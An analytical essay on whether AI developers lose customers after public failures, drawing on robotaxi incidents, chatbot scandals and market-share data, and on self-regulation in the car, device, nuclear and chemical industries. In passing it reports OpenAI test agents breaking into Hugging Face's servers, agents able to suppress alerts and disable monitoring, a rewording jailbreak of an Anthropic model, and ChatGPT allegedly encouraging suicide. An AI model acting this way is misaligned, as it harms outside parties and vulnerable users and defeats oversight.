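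Waymo's own records could provide a better test. Researchers could compare how many people opened its app to request a ride in San Francisco and in Phoenix, before and after October 2023. Counting requests would capture lost demand that a count of completed rides would miss. If requests fell in San Francisco, where the collision was local news, but not in Phoenix, spillover would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to count requests from former Cruise customers separately, because these could offset the fall.

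### How the companies responded

Rivals reacted differently in 2018 and 2023. After the Tempe death, Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplied Uber, suspended their own tests on public roads. After the Cruise collision, most rivals carried on, and they generally dismissed Cruise's troubles as the result of expanding before its technology was ready. They may have had more confidence in their cars by then. They also had more to lose from a pause, since some were earning money from passengers or seeking investment. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, had just raised $105 million.

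A pause prevents crashes while it lasts, but it makes later driving safer only if the company changes something. Federal investigators found that Uber had disabled the emergency braking system built into its Volvo test cars while its own software was driving, and that the operator who should have been watching the road was streaming a television show. When Uber resumed testing, it addressed these causes of the death by leaving Volvo's system on and putting two employees in each car.

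The industry also created two joint bodies in 2019. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies and nonprofit groups, explains the technology to the public through events and educational material but does not set safety rules for its members. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, which Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed with the engineering society SAE, publishes recommended practices. One of the earliest covers how to select, train and supervise the people who monitor test cars, the weakness that the Tempe crash had exposed.

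The consortium's advice could make testing safer, although companies are free to ignore it. PAVE can change only what people believe, and its effect on safety incentives is uncertain. A failure is more likely to damage the reputation of the product that failed if PAVE helps people tell a supervised system from a driverless one, but if it merely reassures them, each company has less to lose from a crash. MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026) covers Waymo's first national brand campaign, which also leaves the cars unchanged. But the campaign may make the company more careful, since a serious crash would now contradict its advertising.

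Cruise and Waymo both released studies claiming that their cars were safer than human drivers, but outside experts told Axios that the data were limited or skewed. Waymo's mileage figures are more useful because they let IIHS calculate crash rates itself. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes such figures voluntarily.

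Most operators do not publish their mileage, so keeping it secret probably does them little commercial harm. If customers assumed the worst about companies that kept it secret, every operator with a reasonable record would publish. A federal requirement to report mileage would let outsiders compare all operators, including those with the worst records.

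## Failures of chatbots and AI agents

Someone who stops trusting a chatbot can switch to a rival within minutes, often for free. If failures drive customers away from AI developers, the losses should be easier to detect with chatbots than with robotaxis, whose riders had few alternatives.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish few sales figures, so most of the numbers come from outside firms. Similarweb estimates visits to websites, while Sensor Tower and Apptopia estimate the use of phone apps. Ramp, which provides company credit cards, counts how many of its business customers pay each developer. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Ramp's sample covers more than 70,000 American organisations, many of them in technology. The app and web figures leave out the use of models inside other companies' products.

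### Tay, Bard and Gemini's pictures

In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, an experimental chatbot on Twitter, within a day of launching it, because users got it to post racist messages. Tay was not a paid product, and no published figures indicate that Microsoft's paid products lost sales because of the incident. Microsoft gave its next English-language chatbot a different name, Zo.

Google's first advertisement for its chatbot Bard, in February 2023, contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% on the day the error made the news, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and investors were probably more worried about Google's search business than about the error. The shares regained their earlier price in about two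 months.

A year later Google stopped Gemini, Bard's successor, from making pictures of people after it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday. They recovered three weeks later, on a report that Apple might build Gemini into the iPhone, so the episode had evidently not deterred one of Google's largest potential customers.

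Neither failure did lasting damage to Gemini's popularity. Its share of visits to AI websites rose from 8.9% to 27.3% in the year to May 2026, according to Similarweb figures in PPC Land. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) links part of that growth to the viral success of Nano Banana Pro, Google's new tool for image generation, the feature that had embarrassed the company in 2024.

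### Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images

xAI lost one government customer for about two months after Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. *Wired* reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for American federal agencies, dropped xAI from a planned purchasing deal because of the posts. But the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts, and the General Services Administration signed a deal with xAI in September. Tesla, which Elon Musk runs along with xAI, also began putting Grok into new cars in July.

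Grok's use grew over the following months. Nolan reports Apptopia figures that put its share of the chatbot app market at 1.6% in January 2025 and 15.2% a year later. Similarweb's estimates for websites, reported by PPC Land, are much lower, at 2.8% of visits in late May 2025 and 3.8% six months later. These measurements are too far apart in time to show a dip lasting a few weeks, but they rule out a collapse.

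A more serious scandal began in late December 2025, when large numbers of people on X asked Grok to edit photographs to undress women, and sometimes children, and Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after X promised restrictions. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. Also in January, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

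January 2026 was also when Grok reached its record share in Apptopia's figures. Its share of web visits, as measured by Similarweb, was still 3.7% around February and fell to 2.8% by May. The scandal may have contributed to this decline, but Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were gaining users quickly that spring, which could explain all of it.

The images may even have attracted users. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) describes a report which found that adult content made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Much of that content may be legal and harm nobody, but its share of traffic suggests that many people choose Grok because it allows what rivals forbid. xAI might lose those customers if it added safeguards. Almost all the pressure on it to add them came from governments.

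Businesses have also bought more from xAI since then. The company became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and Ramp now lists it as SpaceXAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid xAI in October, up from 4.1% in September. Anthropic's share was seven times as large. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, attributes xAI's growth to its coding tools and a popular agent. The growth is some evidence against lasting damage to the company's other products, although a count of paying customers leaves out any business that rejected xAI because of the scandals.

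### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Seven more private suits followed in November 2025, several of them over other suicides. Boone reports that at least eight states had also sued by November 2026. The states say that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others.

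News of these cases usually names the product, so buyers can easily tell which company to blame. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Eleven involve chatbots and risks such as self-harm or violence, and at least eight of those have titles that name ChatGPT, OpenAI or an OpenAI model. Atherton warns that the counts partly reflect which cases the editors chose to research. ChatGPT's far larger user base than any other chatbot's may also help explain its share.

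ChatGPT kept growing anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* gives about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October, 900 million the following February and a billion in July 2026. Growth slowed from about 50 million users a month to about 20 million. The slowdown began after the first lawsuit, but rivals had also improved, and growth is harder when one in eight people online already uses the product each week.

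ChatGPT's falling market share is not good evidence of a penalty either. According to Similarweb figures reported by PPC Land, its share of AI web traffic fell from 86.6% in January 2025 to 76.4% in late May, three months before the Raine family sued. That is a little over two percentage points a month. Over the next year it fell to 52.7%, or about two points a month. The decline did not speed up, as it should have if the lawsuits had driven away many users.

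Businesses also did not leave OpenAI in large numbers when the cases multiplied. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), the share of its customers paying OpenAI rose in December 2025, the month after the seven suits, and fell by less than that in January.

This is a little surprising, because British companies that hurt their own customers lost far more reputation than those that hurt outsiders, and the people who died were ChatGPT's users. Perhaps most users think only vulnerable people are at risk. Parents might react differently, but there are no public monthly data on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, so the total could hide a loss of young users.

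### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

Users left ChatGPT quickly in early 2026 on principle, not because the product had failed. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. OpenAI then agreed to supply the Pentagon. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts OpenAI's contract at $200 million.

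*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the most quoted figure, Sensor Tower's estimate that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the previous day. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and it became the most popular free iPhone app in the country. These estimates are fairly rough, since another tracker, Appfigures, put Claude's Saturday increase at 88% (*ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash*, Invezz, 2026).

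Few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day, so a fourfold rise in uninstalls does not mean that ChatGPT lost a large share of its users. Lee also reports that ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% that Saturday. But chatbot use often drops at weekends, when people are not at work or school, and the number of users was down only 2% from the previous week. Visits to ChatGPT's website were 17% lower on the Sunday than on Lee's comparison date, Monday 23 February, so part of that fall may be a weekend effect too.

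A small loss of users for a large company can be a large gain for a small rival. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if one ChatGPT user in 60 had moved to Claude, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its audience and Claude's would have doubled.

Some of Claude's rise had other causes. Lee notes that the app climbed more than 100 places in the App Store rankings in the 30 days to early March, but only about 20 of them after 22 February. OpenAI had also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that month. Similarweb, quoted by Invezz, warned that politics might not be the only reason for the jump in downloads.

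The surge was short, but Claude kept much of what it gained. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which also uses Sensor Tower's data, found that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by a much smaller margin than before. ChatGPT's uninstalls stayed high for longer, peaking at about 200% above average in the week of 9 to 15 March. Over the year to May, Claude's share of the American market rose from 4.4% to nearly 14%. The Decoder reports that Claude had about 290 million web visits in February and Grok about 299 million, but by late May Claude's share of traffic was three times Grok's.

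*Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of new Claude users still using it after six months also rose, from 25% to 45%. This average covers all new users, so it doesn't show how many of the people who came in protest stayed. Some never really left ChatGPT, since Apptopia found in January that one in five AI users had more than one chatbot app.

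Businesses mostly added Claude instead of replacing ChatGPT with it. The table shows the share of Ramp's customers that paid each developer in 2026. The April figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), those for May and July from Kitson, and those for October from Kharazian.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
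| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | Pentagon dispute |
| May | 41% | 39% | |
| July | almost 44% | about 40% | Export order against Anthropic; break-in at Hugging Face |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | California sued only in November |

Anthropic stood at 30.6% in March and OpenAI at 35.2%, calculated from the changes Axios gives for April. Between January and March, Anthropic gained 11 points while OpenAI lost less than one. Both companies rose by about 7 points in May, which suggests that Ramp may have changed its sample or method, so comparisons across that month are unreliable.

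Mehta (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time*, takes the uninstalls as a sign that users care about trust in a brand and its values, not only about features. That seems right for a minority of them. The episode also shows that users can leave ChatGPT, so the trouble of switching alone cannot explain why they stayed after the suicide lawsuits. But in March people had an unusually clear choice between a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms and one that had signed. After a safety failure, there is seldom a well-known rival that has just visibly done the opposite.

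### Governments that drop a developer

Anthropic lost its largest government customer in the same dispute. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic for insisting on limits to how its product could be used. A developer deciding whether to insist on such limits could expect to win consumers and lose the government as a customer, and nobody has published figures showing which was worth more to Anthropic.

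A second clash, also in June, did concern a possible safety weakness. Roytburg describes media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, got Anthropic's new Fable 5 model to give out information about software vulnerabilities by rewording a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline until 1 July.

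Anthropic called the weakness minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal in any model built to write secure code. If they were right, the government punished one company for a capability its competitors' models also had, which is the opposite of companies sharing a reputation. The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic nevertheless rose between May and July. Businesses seem to have either accepted Anthropic's account or cared more about what its other models could do.

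The order took the product off sale overnight, so it probably gave Anthropic a stronger reason to look for such weaknesses before a launch than any customer reaction did. It also gave rivals a reason to look for them. Amazon sells competing models, and one analyst told Roytburg that it loses little when the leader has a setback. But Amazon may simply have been alarmed by what its researchers found.

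### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's servers. This was arguably the most serious failure of the year, since the agents acted without instructions and harmed another company. It had no visible effect on how many businesses paid OpenAI. Kitson reported a month later that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic that quarter, and OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers was about the same in October as in July.

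Kharazian, whom Kitson quotes, thought that developers liked OpenAI's latest products and that Anthropic's Fable had struggled because of its price and its data storage rules, which included keeping users' data for 30 days. Customers apparently objected to a policy that affected their own files but overlooked the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Those agents were part of an internal test, so buyers could also tell themselves that the products they used were different.

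There are faint signs that business use of AI as a whole paused in August. Kitson reports that nearly 56% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI in July. Kharazian reports 56.8% in October, after gains of 0.66 points in September and 1 point in October, which implies about 55% in August. Spending also dipped in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* points out that many engineers take holidays that month and that the average price of using a model had fallen by 41% since March. Those factors are enough to explain a small dip, and adoption had more than recovered by October.

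No large customer appears to have announced that it was leaving OpenAI because of the break-in, but companies rarely announce such decisions, and many have year-long contracts. Ramp's data also underrepresents the large, cautious organisations most likely to have reacted, such as banks and hospitals, and would miss any that used another payment system.

California's lawsuit is the largest known consequence so far. According to Boone, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, that this made the company a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. If a court ordered OpenAI to give up profits from the risky practices, the penalty could far exceed any lost business that Ramp's figures might not show.

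Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. California also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. The state is suing over OpenAI's conduct, not its reports, so the suit is consistent with regulators' earlier decision to punish Cruise for leaving facts out of a report. But a developer's lawyers may well see a reason to publish less, because California is using facts that OpenAI volunteered as evidence against it.

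Rivals did not measurably gain or lose much. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI among Ramp's customers was about four points in both July and October. The lead would have widened if many businesses had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and both companies' shares should have fallen if businesses had come to distrust all developers equally.

### When the deployer takes the blame

In all these cases the public knew whose AI had failed, but it often does not know when a deployer sells the service. In November 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline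 to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

News organisations around the world covered the decision as a story about Air Canada. The tribunal noted that the airline had given it no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision did not name a supplier. Whoever built the chatbot therefore suffered no damage to its reputation, except perhaps with Air Canada. No published data show whether the airline lost passengers, and the C$812 it was ordered to pay would hardly have changed its testing budget.

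Moffatt's case closely resembles the travel agency case in Tsoy's model, where the developer loses only what its deployers refuse to pay. Even that pressure was probably weak here, because another airline choosing a chatbot could not have avoided Air Canada's supplier without finding out who it was.

The AI Incident Database contains similar cases. In one entry on Atherton's list, a system skipped and misread graduates' names at an Arizona college's ceremony. The entry's title includes the name of the college but not of any supplier. Another entry concerns false quotations from CoCounsel, a legal assistant that is sold under the Westlaw name but runs on other companies' models. Lawyers who read about it will think less of CoCounsel, but few are likely to change their opinion of the underlying model. As more AI reaches people through other companies' products, a growing share of failures may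 be like these.

### Distrust of AI in general

Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In one of them, a September poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

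This distrust is hard to trace to particular failures. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was still about 50% in 2025, despite two more years of publicised failures. Respondents may also be thinking about jobs, schools or electricity bills, and those worries do not depend on a chatbot having failed.

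Polls are even less informative about named developers. No pollster appears to have published answers to the same question about one developer from shortly before and shortly after a failure. App reviews are a poor substitute. The 5,000 one-star reviews that ChatGPT received on 2 March were few for an app with hundreds of millions of users, and a small organised campaign could have produced them. A monthly survey of the same people about OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and AI in general would be cheap, and it would measure how far distrust spreads from one company to others after the next scandal.

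Meanwhile, people are using AI more. Visits to AI websites averaged 9.5 billion a month in the year to May 2026, up 70% on the year before, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. The number of visitors rose by 57%, to 655 million, so visits per visitor rose by about 8%. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, although the figure comes from Ramp, whose customers are more technical than most.

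Distrust of AI and use of it can grow together, partly because someone can believe that AI is bad for society and still find that it saves them an hour a day, as many of the users Beacock and colleagues interviewed did. Someone who gave it up would lose that hour without noticeably changing society. The people who distrust AI and those who are enthusiastic about it are also partly different groups. In *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, Constantin (2026) describes a young cohort that is "opting out" even as the total audience grows.

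Employers make the choice for many other people, and Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. These are largely technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee each month, while the typical business spends about $16. If a scandal drove away a tenth of the other business customers, measured by spending, the developers would lose 2% of their business revenue. They would lose as much if it drove away only one in 40 of the top 1%, again measured by spending.

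So a developer can be hurt more by the bad opinion of a few thousand engineering managers than by that of the general public. Those managers can test a model, but they test mainly for problems that would affect their own work. They will stop buying from a developer whose model deletes their code, but they may not if it harms a teenager or a stranger's servers.

Another reason general distrust is a weak commercial penalty is that customers who feel it have no rival to switch to. Someone angry with OpenAI can use Claude instead, but someone who distrusts every AI company must either go without AI or use it anyway.

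Distrust could still hurt developers considerably through politics, because the 64% who think AI is moving too fast include majorities of both parties. New rules would apply even to developers that had lost no customers.

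## What firms in other industries did after failures

American regulators have recorded every vehicle safety recall since 1966, so the car industry is a good place to check whether companies become more careful after a public failure. Carmakers lose sales after serious recalls, which gives them a clear reason to change, whereas few customers seem to have left AI developers after failures.

### Carmakers after their own recalls

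Large recalls seem to make a company's later cars slightly better. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011 and measured the number of cars each make recalled relative to its sales in the previous year. After larger recalls, buyers reported fewer faults in the make's new cars a year later, and the make had fewer recalls and fewer injuries caused by vehicle faults a year after that.

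The effect on injuries was small. A recall equal to a make's entire sales for a year was followed by about 0.9 fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of 70. Kalaignanam and colleagues also report falls of roughly 4 to 7 injuries, but for an increase in recalls equal to about four years' sales.

Injuries could fall even if the company learned nothing, because a repaired car no longer has the fault. Buyers' reports are better evidence of learning because they cover all of a make's new cars, including models it had not recalled. The improvement was also greater among makes whose models shared more factories, engines and basic designs, probably because a company could apply what it learned from one model to the others. An AI developer whose products run on one base model is in a similar position. The shared model makes spillover between its products more reasonable, but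 one repair to it can also improve all of them.

Companies may learn more from recalls they choose to make than from recalls a regulator forces on them. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examined all recalls by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Voluntary recalls reduced the number of later forced recalls more than forced recalls did. Haunschild and Rhee think this is partly because companies investigate a problem less deeply when a regulator makes them act. But a company that quickly recalls cars voluntarily leaves the regulator fewer faults to act on, so it could have fewer forced recalls without building safer cars.

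Fear for its reputation can also make a company resist or delay a recall. A 1983 newspaper report quoted by Kalaignanam and colleagues described General Motors trying to convince the government that a car losing its rear wheel and axle was not dangerous. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* describes research on 3,117 American recalls between 1966 and 2013, 73% of which came in clusters. The researchers suspected that companies waited for a rival's recall so that their own would attract less attention. If so, drivers kept using faulty cars while the companies waited. Some clusters may instead have come from shared suppliers, since carmakers often buy the same parts and one bad part can lead to several recalls at once.

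### Whether a good reputation makes a company more careful

Carmakers with good reputations lose more than others when they recall cars. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found this in American data from 1975 to 1999. The loss was smaller for specialist carmakers and for those with few equally reputable rivals. Customers apparently left more readily when they could switch to another company they trusted as much. By that logic, a developer with a strong reputation for safety would lose less from a failure if no other developer had one.

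Kalaignanam and colleagues found that after large recalls, reliability improved among brands that consumers rated poorly but did not change significantly among highly rated ones. They suggest that a good name shields a company from criticism and so reduces its motivation to improve. *The Liability of Good Reputation* found that respected companies lose more after a recall, which should give them more reason to improve. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless managers at respected companies underestimate that loss or blame the recall on bad luck.

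Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, found that carmakers with average reputations had the most severe recalls. Rhee studied 46 carmakers and 1,853 recalls between 1975 and 1999, and measured each company's reputation by its *Consumer Reports* reliability ratings over the previous five years. The estimates imply that a company with an average reputation had about 15% more severe recalls the following year than a similar company with a poor reputation, and about 20% more than one with a good reputation. Rhee's explanation is that companies with a poor reputation want to catch up with their rivals and companies with a good one want to protect it, while those in the middle feel neither pressure strongly.

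Rhee agrees with Kalaignanam and colleagues that a poor reputation can motivate a company to improve, but they disagree about the effect of a good one. However, Rhee looked at how recalls changed from year to year, whether or not the company had just had a large recall, while Kalaignanam and colleagues looked at what followed an increase in recalls. Both studies infer motives from results. Rhee interviewed managers at Buick, Ford, Hyundai and Toyota, who said carmakers had the money and skill to prevent recalls. A research manager at Toyota blamed "carelessness or inappropriate resource allocation".

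Those managers also said that carmakers focus on preventing severe recalls, and Rhee notes that only severe recalls hurt sales. This is mostly reassuring, because severe recalls involve the worst dangers. But reputation was a poor guide to recalls overall. In 1999 Lexus had the best reputation in the data and Hyundai the worst, yet both announced the same number of recalls. A company has less reason to prevent failures if its reputation barely reflects how often they happen.

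### How rivals respond

A sales manager at Buick told Rhee that a recall gives competitors "a golden chance to show off". Medical device makers seem to take that chance by bringing out new products sooner. In *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) used American recalls from 2003 to 2015 to study how long companies took to submit their next device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve it before sale.

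Companies submitted a new device of the simpler kind every 160 days on average. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's own recalls delayed its next submission by 75 days, while the same increase in rivals' recalls brought it forward by 42 days. For example, Guidant recalled several of its implanted heart defibrillators in 2005 after patients died, and did not submit a new one for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new defibrillators soon after the recall.

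Companies may not use delays like Guidant's to make their products safer. A later version of the study, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, found no evidence that the time a company took after a recall predicted the quality of its later products. The researchers concluded that recalls mostly distract companies. Their estimates also changed considerably from the earlier version. A company's own recall delayed its next product by up to 43 days, and only listed companies and those with broad product ranges sped up after rivals' recalls.

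Hurrying did not measurably harm quality either, but the FDA's review limits how far a device maker can cut corners. Few AI products have to pass a comparable review, so a developer that rushed out a chatbot while a rival was in trouble could do more damage. Losing customers to competitors would punish a company for a failure, but the chance to win those customers would also encourage the competitors to take risks.

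Rivals can also learn from a failure. *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Bathwater* (Akari, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2024) studied companies whose products had problems after reaching the market. These companies spent more on research and invested further in the safety of their existing products, and their competitors made similar investments. Products that received this investment were more likely to win approval, and later problems became rarer and less severe.

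This is some of the most direct evidence that failures lead to safety investment, both at the company responsible and at its rivals. Yet the investment did little to reverse the fall in demand. If companies expected that, they must have invested for other reasons, such as avoiding another failure or satisfying regulators. If they hoped to win customers back, they might be less willing to invest next time.

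### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

A company can also try to make its rivals safer. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for this purpose after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because they feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is a book about INPO.

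INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses an operator in front of its peers. A bad grade can also raise the operator's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurance company considers the grades when it sets them.

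The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, makes these pressures harder to ignore. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then do its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO normally keeps its findings private, so operators can be fairly open with its inspectors, but an operator that refuses to improve risks losing that privacy.

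American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the late 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. Since every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) notes that programmes in other concentrated industries are hard to evaluate for the same reason.

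### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry faced a similar problem after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. King and Lenox cite industry polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Trade associations tend to adopt environmental codes under these conditions, according to Nash, who found such codes only in industries that people saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or unable to control themselves.

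In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members, about 180 companies, to take part. The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but companies could choose their own targets. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox note that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had expelled no one for falling short.

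King and Lenox examined whether such a programme could work without penalties. Members might still improve because they feared embarrassment in front of other chief executives, came to share the programme's values or learned better methods from one another. But companies might also join to hide a bad record, or sign the codes and do little else. In a simple comparison, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox tracked changes within each company, to account for lasting differences between members and non-members, they found no significant effect from the programme.

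Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise both results. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse in the simple comparison than it really was. The other analysis relied on the few plants that joined or left during the study, and on poor output data. A plant whose production had fallen by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

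Their own study covers 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, they used conditions at each company's other plants. For example, local pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but should not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. On average, members' plants did not cut pollution per employee any more than similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, their air pollution, weighted by how toxic each chemical was, was 7% to 9% higher than it would otherwise have been. The average plant's figure was falling by 6% a year, so this difference is roughly a year's progress.

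The method assumes that Dow would not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plant in Louisiana, which is doubtful, although the researchers checked this statistically. The number of employees is also only a rough measure of output. But two studies with different methods found no reduction, so the programme probably did little to reduce pollution in its first decade.

Responsible Care may have had a different effect on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists found that member plants had substantially fewer accidents than similar plants outside the program. Members may have focused on preventing accidents because an explosion makes the news and can damage the whole industry, whereas few people notice a small rise in emissions.

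### Protecting a reputation without earning it

Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation even though it did not reduce pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this spillover shrank after the programme began. If members were having fewer accidents, investors had some reason to worry less when another company had one. But investors could not have learned much from membership alone, since no outsider had checked what members did.

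King and Lenox describe how a programme can act as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could use those differences to tell careful companies from careless ones. Once all of them sign the same codes, they look alike. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because a company that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice. This lasts only while outsiders cannot easily find out how members behave.

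A programme that reduces spillover can also weaken the pressure companies put on one another. In the earlier illustration with five developers, extra testing by one developer was worth 8 to its four rivals combined. If a shared code of conduct halved the spillover, the testing would be worth only 4 to them, so they would have less reason to help pay for it or to complain if the developer skipped it. Nuclear operators still had reason to press one another, because INPO did not give them a public badge that would protect their reputations when another operator failed.

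Responsible Care later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included outside verification. The pollution studies therefore provide little evidence about Responsible Care after 2002.

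### What made the difference

The table compares INPO with Responsible Care before those changes.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All American nuclear operators | About 180 chemical companies, with many others outside |
| Failures the industry feared | Reactor accidents, which are highly visible | Accidents, but also pollution that few people notice |
| Checks | Inspections by INPO staff and other operators | Companies assessed themselves |
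| Penalties | Embarrassment, higher premiums, exposure to the regulator | Expulsion, which the association did not use |
| Regulator's role | Could act on INPO's findings and close a plant | Enforced environmental law separately from the programme |

With only two cases, which differ in many ways, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Inspection probably mattered a great deal, because without it nobody knows which company to embarrass or penalise. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies the main threats to such programmes as bad companies joining, members cutting corners and companies free-riding on others' efforts. Inspection helps with the first two, but a company that stays outside the programme can still free-ride.

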